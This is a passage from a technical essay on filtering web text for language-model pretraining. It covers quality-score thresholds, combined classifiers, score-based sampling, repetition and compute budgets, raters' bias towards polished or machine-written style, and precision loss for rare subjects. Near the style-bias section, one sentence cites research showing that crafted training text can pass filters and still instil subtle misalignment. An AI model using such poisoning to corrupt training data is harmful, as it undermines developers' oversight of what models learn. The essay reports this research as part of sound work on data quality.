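If a developer switches from rater A to rater B and leaves the threshold at 3, the corpus becomes more than twice as large and has half the precision, even though B is the better rater. If the developer had kept the top 12% instead, the filter would have selected 1.2 billion tokens with either rater, and switching to B would have improved the result a little.

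Keeping a fixed percentage of documents works less well than a fixed threshold when the documents change and the rater doesn't. Suppose the next crawl contains more spam, so that only 500,000 of its 10 million documents are good, and rater A scores good and bad documents as it did before. With a threshold of 3, the filter keeps about 870,000 documents, of which 41% are good. Keeping the top 12% means keeping 1.2 million documents, including some that scored 2, which lowers precision to 31%. Both rules lose precision because good documents are rarer, and the loss becomes severe when only a tiny share of the corpus meets the criteria.

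A developer can guard against both changes by storing the raw scores and comparing their histogram with the previous one before filtering. If the histogram has shifted, rescoring an old batch of documents shows whether the rater or the crawl changed.

### Minimums on several scores

A developer who has several scores for each document can set a minimum for each score. Li and colleagues set four minimums for CuraWeb, on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any document that fell below any of them. This cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, a loss of 32%. Elsewhere the paper gives the loss as 24.8%, which doesn't match those counts. They say only that the cut-offs were empirically determined.

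If a document must meet a separate minimum on every score, a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another, and the combined filter can remove more documents than expected. If 90% of documents pass each of four unrelated tests, only 66% pass all four. If one of the scores then drifts down so that only 60% pass that test, the total falls to 44%.

Garrod and colleagues defined their minimums as percentiles, which removes the problem of drift in a single score. They kept documents that scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. If the scores had been unrelated, 12.5% of documents would have passed, compared with 50% if they had been identical. They kept 16% of 322 million documents, so the scores were only weakly related. In one run, they accidentally used different cut-offs, at the 42nd, 34th and 70th percentiles.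 Such mistakes are easy to make with many thresholds and hard to notice afterwards, because the share kept may look plausible. It's therefore worth saving the exact thresholds with every filtered dataset.

CuraWeb's minimums had the side effect of lowering the documents' average knowledge score from 0.675 to 0.400. The removed documents must therefore have averaged about 1.25, roughly three times the average of those that stayed. Three of the four minimums concern how a text is presented, so perhaps dense technical pages with formulas and broken layout failed on writing or completeness. Benchmark results were about the same when the team left this filter out.

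Later in the process, Li and colleagues also filtered documents by value. They added up each document's scores for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning, and removed documents with a total of 1 or less. With a sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. The average knowledge score rose from 0.352 to 0.942, but this filter could not restore documents that the earlier minimum scores had removed.

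### Nemotron-CC's combined classifiers and bands

Su and colleagues did the reverse for Nemotron-CC and counted a document as good if any of three classifiers ranked it highly. Two were student classifiers built like FineWeb-Edu's, each trained on labels from a different rater, and the third was DCLM's reference-set classifier. The team used each classifier's scores to sort the corpus into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, then gave every document the highest of its three group numbers.

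The top group held 12.6% of the tokens. It would have held 5% if the three classifiers had selected the same documents, and 14% ($1-0.95^3$) if their selections had been unrelated, so they mostly selected different documents. In a separate check on one crawl, the team pooled the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier or DCLM's scored as high quality, and found that only 10% were on both lists.

The combination labelled 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 8% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 11% for DCLM's. Models trained for a trillion tokens on these selections averaged 59.4 with the combination, 59.0 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 58.4 with DCLM's. The larger selection was probably repeated fewer times in these runs, which may explain some of its lead. Even so, the combination kept about three times as much text as FineWeb-Edu's classifier without lowering the average, which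 suggests that each classifier on its own had been discarding a lot of useful material.

A high group number means only that at least one classifier gave the document a high score. To find out which groups were useful, Su and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from one group. They repeated this for each of the other groups, averaged each resulting model's scores on nine tests, and used the averages to merge the 20 groups into five bands.

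| Band | Groups | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% |

The bands let a developer repeat the best text, thin out the rest or have a language model rewrite some of it. The team rewrote the low band in the style of an encyclopaedia to reduce noise and errors, which raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0 in a test. The bands depend on rank, so they don't change if the classifier starts scoring everything higher. But if it starts ranking documents differently, the bands may no longer match the measured results, and the team would have to repeat the training tests.

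### Sampling by score

A developer can give documents with higher scores a better chance of entering the training data, instead of keeping only those above a threshold. The effect of a change in scores then depends on the formula. If the chance is proportional to the score, a document with a 4 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with a 2. If a new rater scores both documents one point higher, the ratio falls to 5:3, and the selection becomes less strict even though nobody decided to relax it.

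Li and colleagues used a more elaborate formula for the last step of CuraWeb. They combined value (60%) with a measure of how unusual the document is (40%), and rescaled the result so that the lowest document in the corpus gets 0 and the highest gets 1. For a document with rescaled score $x$, the chance of selection is proportional to

$$x^{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-a)}}$$

The power $n$ widens the gaps between documents, and the fraction acts as a soft threshold around $a$. A larger $k$ makes the threshold sharper. With invented settings of $n=2$, $k=20$ and $a=0.5$, a document at 0.9 is about two and a half times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.6, and 500 times as likely as one at 0.3. When the team replaced this step with uniform sampling, benchmark results dropped.

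Rescaling cancels a shift that affects all documents equally, but it makes the formula sensitive to extreme scores. If one new document scores 1.5 on the old scale, every other score falls by a third. A document that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, which is below the soft threshold, even though the document itself hasn't changed.

The score can also determine how many copies of a document to keep. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested this by training models of 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. When they selected from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM, single copies of the highest-scoring documents worked best, averaging 46.1 on 22 tests compared with 44.4 for a random selection. When they selected from only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, the best rule was to increase the number of copies with the score, up to five, which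 averaged 41.2. Using five copies of only the highest-scoring documents averaged 40.4, as did using as many different documents as possible. The gap is small, but it makes sense that a graded rule helps more when good text is scarce.

### Marin's learned weights

In the systems above, people chose the weights by hand or after a few experiments. Held describes a more systematic approach in Marin's Datakit, the pipeline that sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands. Datakit uses separate cut-offs between bands for code, prose and mathematics. With shared cut-offs, a scorer that generally gives code lower marks than prose would put most of the code in the bottom bands.

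To set the sampling weights, the team trained about a thousand small models, each on a different mixture, and measured their performance on benchmarks. A regression fitted to the results predicts a mixture's performance from its 200 weights, so the team could compare mixtures it hadn't trained a model on. A low-scoring band can have a weight above zero, and Held argues that some messy text is useful because models will have to process plenty of it.

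A thousand runs is only about five per weight, so the estimates for individual groups must be rough. A small run may not get through even a tiny group once, whereas a run of many trillions of tokens could repeat it dozens of times. Unless the small runs imitate that repetition, the regression will tend to give too much weight to small groups of excellent documents. If a new scorer moves documents between bands, the old weights will apply to different text. Resetting the cut-offs so that each band keeps its former share of documents would fix a simple shift in the scores, but a change in the ranking would need new runs.

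### How the training budget changes the best threshold

A strict cut leaves less text, and a long training run has to repeat it. If the pool holds $U$ tokens, the filter keeps a share $f$ of them and the run reads $D$ tokens, the model goes through the kept text

$$\frac{D}{fU}$$

times. A run of 15 trillion tokens, the length that Meta used for Llama 3.1, would read FineWeb-Edu about 11.5 times and the looser version 2.8 times. Both contain many near-copies. Su and colleagues estimate that they hold only 0.2 and 1.1 trillion tokens of distinct text, which the model would then see about 75 and 14 times. Earlier research had found that returns fall off noticeably after about four passes.

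Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this trade-off for models that match images with captions. Their filter kept the best 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs. When the model trained on 128 million examples, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million examples, the model did better with no filter at all. By then, it had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times. They assumed that the usefulness of an example, $b$ at first sight, decays with a half-life of $\tau$ repetitions:

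$$b_{k+1}=b\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $k$ is the number of times the model has already seen it. With a half-life of four, a document that starts out twice as useful as another is worth only as much as the other's first reading by the time the model sees it a fifth time. From then on, lowering the threshold adds more than repeating the better document.

Language models show signs of the same crossover. *Recycling the Web* (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on 144 billion tokens. When the pool held 140 billion tokens, models trained on the top 10%, repeated ten times, averaged 0.345 on 22 tests, while those trained on the top 20%, repeated five times, averaged 0.351. When the pool was twice as large, which halved the repetition, models trained on the top 10% scored higher, 0.356 to 0.344. These gaps are small enough to be partly chance, but they are in the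 expected direction.

Changing the training settings can make repetition less harmful. Fang and colleagues adjusted weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and reduces memorisation of the training data. With ten passes over a DCLM subset, doubling weight decay raised a 12.6-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.489 to 0.523. With the right weight decay, ten passes over DCLM's top 10% beat a single pass over the whole pool it came from. Rewriting the repeated text also helps. When Su and colleagues replaced four of eight passes over high-quality text with rewritten versions, the average score rose from 55.8 to 56.7.

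Larger training budgets favour looser cuts even without repetition. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC by their similarity to benchmark questions. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, increasing model size along with the amount of text. The best choice was 3% at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 30% at $10^{23}$. They summarised the trend as

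$$F=4\times10^{-5}\cdot C^{0.25}$$

where $F$ is the best percentage to keep and $C$ the number of operations. The best share doubles whenever computation increases sixteenfold. Larger models seem better able to learn from varied, noisy text. When the team kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best cut loosened much more slowly.

A developer who chooses a threshold with small experiments is therefore likely to make it too strict. The runs behind FineWeb-Edu's cut at 3 took about $3\times10^{20}$ operations each. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2,500 times as many, and by this formula the best share of the pool to keep would be seven times as large. The exact factor is doubtful, because the formula comes from another scorer and another pool, and the runs used to fit it went no higher than $6\times10^{21}$ operations. The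 developer can at least reproduce the full run's repetition of data by shrinking the pool in proportion. To imitate 15 trillion tokens of training on FineWeb-Edu, a test run of 30 billion tokens would draw on only 2.6 billion tokens of it.

Mohri and colleagues asked whether any filter is worth using when there is enough computation. They applied five standard filters to 670 million tokens of raw crawl text, then trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions for as long as the models kept improving. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat the versions from the four filters looser than DCLM's. The comparison puts DCLM's filter at a disadvantage because it left only about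 14 million tokens, which a run of 10 billion tokens would have repeated about 700 times.

For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri et al. project that training on unfiltered data will overtake training on data filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. If Mizrahi's formula held that far, keeping everything would become the best choice at only $4\times10^{25}$ operations. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25,000, partly because Mizrahi's formula is based on Nemotron-CC, a cleaned corpus, while Mohri's pool is raw crawl text. Neither estimate is reliable enough to set a threshold, but both imply that the right threshold for one generation of models will be too strict for much larger models.

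The threshold can also change during a single run. DCLM tightened its threshold from the top 10% to the top 7% for the final stage of training, when a developer needs fewer tokens and can filter more strictly. It is less clear whether the timing itself helps. Fang and colleagues trained models on less strictly filtered data and saved DCLM text for the last 10% or 20% of the run. These models did no better than models trained with the same amount of DCLM text mixed in from the start.

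## Well-presented documents with little content that score high

Some pages will pass even a carefully set threshold because of how they are written. One such page, which FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 4.17 out of 5, describes a classroom worksheet on binary code in which pupils decode a hidden message. The page recommends the worksheet for homework or early finishers, mentions a teaching standard and credits the clip art, but it contains no binary code and doesn't explain how binary works.

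### Why presentation raises the score

The rubric is part of the cause. Four of the five criteria in the FineWeb-Edu prompt refer to how a page is written, and none of them covers whether the page is true. A rater that follows the prompt will give some credit for tidy prose, and it has no instruction to deduct points when the content is false.

Raters may also reward style more than the rubric intends. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models acting as judges chose eloquent answers over more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the writing.

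The student classifier can add a bias of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl has 1,000 pages in the style of an encyclopaedia, and 800 of them have real content. A student that recognises only the style keeps all 1,000, so its precision is 80%, which seems acceptable in testing. Language models make polished text easier to produce, and the next crawl has another 1,000 such pages, only 100 of them with real content. The same student now keeps all 2,000 pages, and its precision falls to 45%.

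A reference-set classifier can learn to favour good presentation from its examples. *GneissWeb* trained one on 200,000 good documents, of which 190,000 were textbooks, stories, blog posts and how-to articles written by a Mixtral model. The bad examples were web pages that had scored 2 or less. The classifier could easily tell the two groups apart by recognising Mixtral's style.

### Rewriting 100,000 pages

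Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to change the style of pages without changing their content. They had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, add nothing, preserve names, dates and places, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers that NVIDIA built for Nemotron-CC.

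| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to pass at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The 6% for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7%, which may be the Mixtral classifier's figure used by mistake. Even 6% is a lot for such a strict filter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier passed 7.5% of the test pages in its model card, so on a similar sample, passing another 6% of the pages would increase the number kept by about four fifths.

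FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average rise, but it let more pages past the threshold than the Nemotron-4 version did. It was also the weakest of the three at a threshold of 4, where it let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. The average change is a poor guide to a filter's behaviour, which depends on how many pages cross the threshold.

Some pages probably needed only a small increase to pass, such as from 2.4 to 2.5 if the developer rounds the scores. Other scores rose much more. In one example from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, a customer's note about a cup of rose and chocolate tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3. The rewritten version has a title and refers to "the user" instead of "I", but it is still just a note about the tea. An invitation to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, enough for the looser version of FineWeb-Edu. The worksheet page already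 read like teaching material, and its score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

The researchers also tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject categories, and the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every category. However, all three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier with a different design might respond less to the rewriting.

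### How much of the error comes from the rater

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students score each of 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, to find out whether the classifiers or the labels used to train them were at fault. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, the rater in this test, so at least part of the error comes from the rater. The annotators in the earlier study by Ali and colleagues also gave pages much lower scores than Llama did.

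The 0.77 gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of web pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, then sampled them so that each of the rater's scores appeared equally often. Most web pages deserve a low score, so a page picked because the rater gave it a 4 or a 5 is more likely to be overrated than underrated.

The human check also doesn't show that the rater was rewarding style. If Llama gave every page 0.77 points too many, it would do so before and after rewriting, and the rewriting would have no effect. To isolate style, people and the rater both need to score both versions. If $r$ is the rater's average score and $h$ is the human one, the undeserved part of the rise is

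$$(r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}})-(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the rater's average score rises from 1.2 to 1.6 while the human average rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The rater's average rose by 0.4 and the human average by only 0.1, so 0.3 of the rater's increase is undeserved. If the student's average rises by 0.5 on the same pages, the student has added another 0.1 to the undeserved increase.

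### Whether the pages deserve their higher scores

Rewriting can also remove clutter, repair broken sentences and put scattered facts in order. A rubric that rewards clarity should give some credit for that, and readers may agree that the text has improved. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with a model's paraphrases and tended to find the paraphrases clearer and more exciting. They were divided over which versions were more trustworthy, and for many texts they preferred the original or had no clear preference.

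Rewritten pages can also be more useful for training. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their results on 12 benchmarks. The table's high-scoring pages got a 4 or 5 from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and its low-scoring pages got a 0 or 1.

| Training text | Average result |
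|---|---|
| High-scoring originals | 11.82 |
| Half high-scoring originals, half high-scoring pages rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Half high-scoring originals, half high-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half high-scoring originals, half low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.99 |
| Low-scoring originals | 8.83 |
| Half low-scoring originals, half low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials | 9.63 |

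Adding Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average by 1.3 points, though about half of the gain came from one reading-comprehension test. Adding rewrites of low-scoring pages that the filter would have discarded also worked better than using only high-scoring originals. The higher scores of some pages in the Wikipedia-style experiment may therefore have been justified.

These results don't show how many. The low-scoring pages became tutorials instead of encyclopaedia articles, and the small rewriting model may have added or lost facts. The mixtures also gave the model more varied text, which can help on its own. A run that mixed in the low-scoring pages without rewriting them would show how much of the gain came from variety. Content still mattered, because rewritten low-scoring pages did 1.3 points worse than rewritten high-scoring ones.

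Some developers rewrite pages to improve them. *Recycling the Web* starts from the hypothesis that poor structure keeps many pages with useful content from being good training examples. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the makers of ELMOD, a German language model for phones, rewrote pages that scored between 1.5 and 2, just below their high-quality range.

The score of rewritten text is a poor guide to whether the rewriting worked. Hugging Face compared scores with training results across more than 80 rewriting experiments. The education score of the rewritten text had a rank correlation of −0.08 with the average benchmark result, which is indistinguishable from zero. The score from DCLM's classifier had a correlation of 0.56, but rewriting raised it in nearly every experiment, including those that produced weak models. The examples of good text used to train that classifier include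 machine-written instruction data, which may be why it gives rewritten text higher scores.

In most of these experiments, the education score fell after rewriting, the opposite of what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found. Many runs started with high-scoring pages, which had more room to fall, and turned them into tables, question lists or mathematics problems. Those formats lowered the education score but gave some of the best training results. So not every kind of machine rewriting raises the score, but an encyclopaedic style seems to.

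Training a rewriting model to raise a filter's score makes the problem worse. *RePro* (2025) rewarded a model for rewriting pages so that DCLM's classifier scored them highly. The score quickly reached a high value and levelled off. The paper concluded that a measure may be unsuitable for optimisation even if it works well for selecting data.

### An experiment to separate polish from content

A developer could test how much of the rise is deserved by taking pages that score about 1 and pass at 3 once rewritten. The experiment needs four versions of those pages:

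- the originals
- the originals with menus and other clutter deleted, but no sentence changed
- an encyclopaedic rewrite
- an informal rewrite by the same model, with the same facts

It also needs ordinary pages that cover the same subjects and scored 3 without rewriting. People should check a sample of the rewrites for added or missing facts. The developer then trains identical models on equal amounts of each kind of text, with the same other data mixed in.

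If the decluttered pages work as well as the encyclopaedic ones, the benefit came from removing clutter. If the informal rewrites work as well, the encyclopaedic style added nothing, although the filter rewarded it. The ordinary pages that scored 3 show how large an improvement the new score implied. Suppose the models average 40.0 on the originals, 40.6 on the encyclopaedic rewrites and 42.0 on the ordinary pages. Rewriting then achieved

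$$\frac{40.6-40.0}{42.0-40.0}=30\%$$

of the improvement that the score implied.

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) uses part of this design for Portuguese. It takes two sets of pages with different quality scores, 10 billion tokens each, and rewrites both in the same four styles, one of them similar to Wikipedia. Because both sets are rewritten in the same way, comparing them can show whether the original content still matters afterwards.

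### Preference for machine-written text

Models can favour machine-written text even when they aren't told who wrote it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model scored unlabelled stories, some written by people and some by machines, on 11 dimensions. The model's scores differed significantly from the human ones on every dimension, and it systematically preferred the machine-written stories. On some dimensions, it gave all the machine-written stories the same score, even though they came from different models. Stories are very different from textbook pages, but a filter's rater also sees mostly unlabelled text.

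Evidence on explicit labels is less consistent. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Claude scored a chess text higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored an economics text lower when the label named a rival. That study used only four texts, and the paper calls its estimates "not very reliable".

Machine-written text doesn't always score well, though. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) ran human and machine-written social media comments through standard filters, including an NVIDIA education classifier with Nemotron-4 labels. Both kinds of comment often scored poorly, as the filters tended to give higher scores to structured text with a lot of knowledge in it. When several models wrote the comments, more of them passed the filters, but their quality scores didn't rise. These results fit the idea that the filters respond to an encyclopaedic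 style, which models often use unless asked for something else.

A filter that favours this style could put too much of it in the training corpus. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text were notably worse at predicting many other kinds of text. Rephrased web text worked best at around 30% of the training mixture.

### False statements, typos and length

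A false page can be as well presented as a true one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers written to look better than plain correct ones. One calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. Another cites a 2021 paper as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. The examples don't show how often such answers mislead raters.

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) measured how much style affects whether models accept false information. The researchers gave models false passages in six styles and asked multiple-choice questions. On simple factual questions, passages written like Wikipedia entries or scientific references misled the models more. On questions that took several steps of reasoning, passages written like news reports or in confident language misled them more. The study tested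 answering rather than rating, but a rater that accepts a false passage as true is unlikely to mark it down. Adding accuracy to the rubric would help mainly where the rater already has the relevant facts.

Rough spelling can have the opposite effect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to text and asked four models to judge it for social bias. In the least robust models, the noise made neutral answers look biased up to 120 times as often as it hid real bias. The typos were artificial and the models weren't rating quality, but a model whose judgments change with spelling could easily underrate a useful page full of typos.

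Model judges also sometimes score longer answers higher, whatever their content. *BiasScope* (2026) lists this as a known bias. Length bias can't explain much of the Wikipedia-style result, because the prompt kept each rewrite close to the original length. There is also little reason to design a filter that rewards length. In Hugging Face's experiments, rewrites ranged from about a quarter of the original length to one and a half times as long, and length had no meaningful relationship with training results.

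All of these errors can happen when nobody is trying to fool the filter. People can also design text that passes a screen and still harms the model trained on it, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). A high quality score is therefore no evidence that a document is safe to train on.

### Making polish count for less

One remedy is to score writing and knowledge on separate scales, as Li and colleagues do. A polished page with no content could then get 3 for writing and 0 for knowledge, and a minimum knowledge score would remove it.

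This works only if the rater scores writing and knowledge independently. A developer can check this by improving the writing of a few hundred pages without changing their facts, then scoring them again. The writing scores should rise and the knowledge scores should stay about the same. If the knowledge scores rise too, the developer should read some of those pages to see whether the rewriting made their content easier to find or only made them sound more authoritative.

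For a reference-set classifier, the developer can change the bad examples. *Recycling the Web* needed to filter its own rewritten pages, and DCLM's good examples already included machine-written text. It drew the bad examples at random from the rewritten pages, so the classifier could no longer separate good from bad just by recognising machine-written text.

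## Off-topic documents that pass a filter for a rare subject

Filtering for one subject is harder than filtering for general quality because the wanted pages are rarer. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps about 9% of its pool, whereas *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. When so few pages are on topic, even a filter that rarely misjudges a page can produce a corpus made up largely of off-topic ones.

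### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose a corpus has $N$ documents and a share $p$ of them, the prevalence, deals with the subject. A filter with recall $r$ keeps $prN$ of these. If it also keeps a share $f$ of the unsuitable documents, that adds another $(1-p)fN$. Dividing the first figure by the total kept gives the precision, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

The table applies one filter, with $r=0.82$ and $f=0.02$, to two corpora of a million documents.

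| | Prevalence 8% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the subject | 80,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, kept | 65,600 | 820 |
| Unsuitable documents kept | 18,400 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 78% | 4% |

The filter rejects 98% of unsuitable documents in both corpora, but the second has 999 unsuitable documents for every suitable one. Even if recall were perfect and the filter passed all 1,000 suitable documents, precision would rise only to 4.8%.

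Rearranging the formula gives the value of $f$ needed for a chosen precision $P$:

$$f=\frac{pr(1-P)}{(1-p)P}$$

For 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.1%, the filter can keep only about one unsuitable document in 11,000 ($f$ ≈ 0.00009). At 8% prevalence, it could keep one in 126. An error rate as low as one in 11,000 is also hard to confirm. A filter that keeps one unsuitable document in 1,000 has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 1,000 such documents, yet its precision at 0.1% prevalence would be only 45%.

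Raising recall usually raises $f$ as well. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-CC-Math* that a lightweight classifier's precision fell drastically when they tried to make it find more technical pages in Common Crawl.

### What slips through

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give some of the most useful published examples in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered their training data to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon, and they printed a few randomly chosen documents that the filter had flagged. A filter meant to collect text on a subject can go wrong in the same ways.

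Many of the errors are pages that mention the subject but are about something else. The filter flagged a news article on oil prices that mentions the Omicron strain of Covid only as a threat to demand. It also flagged Wikipedia's article on a college basketball tournament that organisers cancelled after one day because of the pandemic.

Mixed pages are harder to classify because part of the text is on the subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical text. One of their training documents describes a hydroponic farm and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing, to explain why sterile growing conditions matter. One score for the whole page can't separate that sentence from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold, which gives long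 documents more chances to be misjudged. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, this rule will flag 4.9% of harmless ten-chunk documents.

A list of keywords can pass a filter because it contains the subject's vocabulary, even though it explains nothing. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for 6,178 technical terms and sent any document with at least two of them for a closer check. The terms include "Taq DNA polymerase" and "DNeasy blood and tissue kit", so a laboratory supplier's price list with both would be sent for that check. A fastText classifier can easily let such lists through too, since it mostly learns vocabulary.

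Menus and boilerplate can contain the same words by accident. A recipe page might carry a column of headlines about a virus. The flagged oil article still ended with the prompts from the website's comment form.

The biology filter wrongly flagged a list of sentences for translation into French, one of them about drought-monitoring centres. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the classifier makes errors on translation tasks because they trained it only on English.

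Code filters have a similar problem with files that are mostly data. A Python file might consist almost entirely of a list of 20,000 map coordinates. The file is valid Python but would teach a model very little about programming. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens might still score it highly because it starts with tidy imports and a helpful comment. One simple rule that catches many of these files is to discard any in which numbers and quoted strings make up most of the characters.

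Some errors have no obvious cause. The biology filter also flagged a question from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, about protecting .NET programs from reverse engineering.

### A mathematics corpus and its errors

*SmolLM2* built a mathematics corpus called FineMath in two passes. It used a classifier to find websites with at least ten promising pages, then used a tool that preserves formulas to re-extract the text of 7.1 billion pages from those and other known mathematics sites. A second classifier, trained on a Llama model's scores for how useful a page is for studying mathematics, then scored every page from 0 to 5.

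Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier* reports that the second classifier had a precision and a recall of 88% at a threshold of 3. Its accuracy was also 88%, which suggests that these are averages over good and bad pages and that the test set had about equal numbers of each. The team had added mathematical pages to the labelled data to balance it, and the 88% applies only to a balanced set. If the classifier kept 88% of good pages and 12% of bad ones in a crawl with 0.5% mathematics, its precision would be about 3.5%. In practice it should do better than that, because many of the bad pages in the test were probably poor mathematics pages, which are harder to reject than pages on unrelated subjects.

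Two later checks of pages chosen with this classifier suggest very different shares of off-topic documents. Essential AI labelled FineMath's documents by subject and found that only 61.9% had mathematics as their main or second subject. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the classifier for their own corpus, then had a Qwen model sort 150,000 random documents from it by subject. Only 4.12% were about something other than mathematics, physics, statistics, chemistry, economics or computer science.

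The corpora differ, but the definition of "on topic" probably explains most of the gap. Physics and economics were common among the FineMath documents that did not count as mathematics. The rubric was about usefulness for studying mathematics, and a worked physics problem can be good algebra practice, so the 38% of documents outside the subject is not an error rate. Models did both checks, and neither team reports how often those models were wrong.

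### A cheap first pass, then a rater

A cascade of classifiers saves computation, but for a rare subject it also raises precision, because each stage passes on a richer mixture. The formula for precision can be rewritten as odds, the ratio of suitable to unsuitable documents:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

Each stage multiplies the odds by its own $r/f$. In the example of a million documents with 1,000 on the subject, a first pass that keeps 95% of those and 2% of the others passes on 950 suitable and 19,980 unsuitable documents. If a rater then keeps 90% of the suitable ones and 1% of the rest, 855 suitable and about 200 unsuitable documents remain. Precision is 81%, recall is 86%, and the rater has read about 2% of the corpus.

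The rater's 1% has to be its error rate on off-topic documents that the first pass let through, which are much harder to classify than random pages. If the rate on those is 10%, precision falls to 30%. O'Brien and colleagues prepared for this by having Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that their keyword search had flagged, then adding them to the classifier's training and test data.

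The first pass still needs high recall. Essential AI measured recall for mathematics filters by taking a sample of 105 million pages and counting how many pages from 42 trusted websites each filter kept.

| Filter | Pages from trusted sites kept | Share of whole sample kept |
|---|---|---|
| Subject label from a 32-billion-parameter rater | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| FastText, strict threshold | 74.6% | 3.8% |
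| FastText, loose threshold | 98.5% | 47.9% |

If mathematics makes up 0.5% of the sample and the recall figures hold for all of it, fastText's precision is about 10% at the strict threshold and 1% at the loose one. Pages on well-known mathematics sites are easier to recognise than proofs on personal blogs. The fastText models were simple, and a developer can train better ones. The test doesn't measure the precision of the rater's own labels, because the 0.5% estimate comes from them.

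*MegaMath* (2025) improved a fastText first pass by repeating it. The first version was trained on pages from an existing mathematics corpus and random web pages from a single crawl. The second round drew on all the crawls and used Llama 3.1 70B to score the filtered pages for relevance to mathematics. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues collected page addresses from four existing mathematics corpora instead of training a first-pass classifier. This gave them 230 million pages, but they couldn't recover pages that all four corpora had missed.

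### Separate questions and second readings

A page on the right subject can still be worthless, such as an advertisement for algebra lessons, and an excellent page can be on the wrong subject. It's therefore safer to ask the model about topic and quality separately and keep only the pages that pass both checks.

Essential AI's labels work this way, with separate answers for subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. When the team selected web pages about programming by subject alone, the filter kept 96.5% of pages from trusted sites and 7.5% of the whole sample. When they also required a suitable type of page, such as documentation or a forum, the filter still kept 94.9% of pages from trusted sites but only 4.8% of the whole sample.

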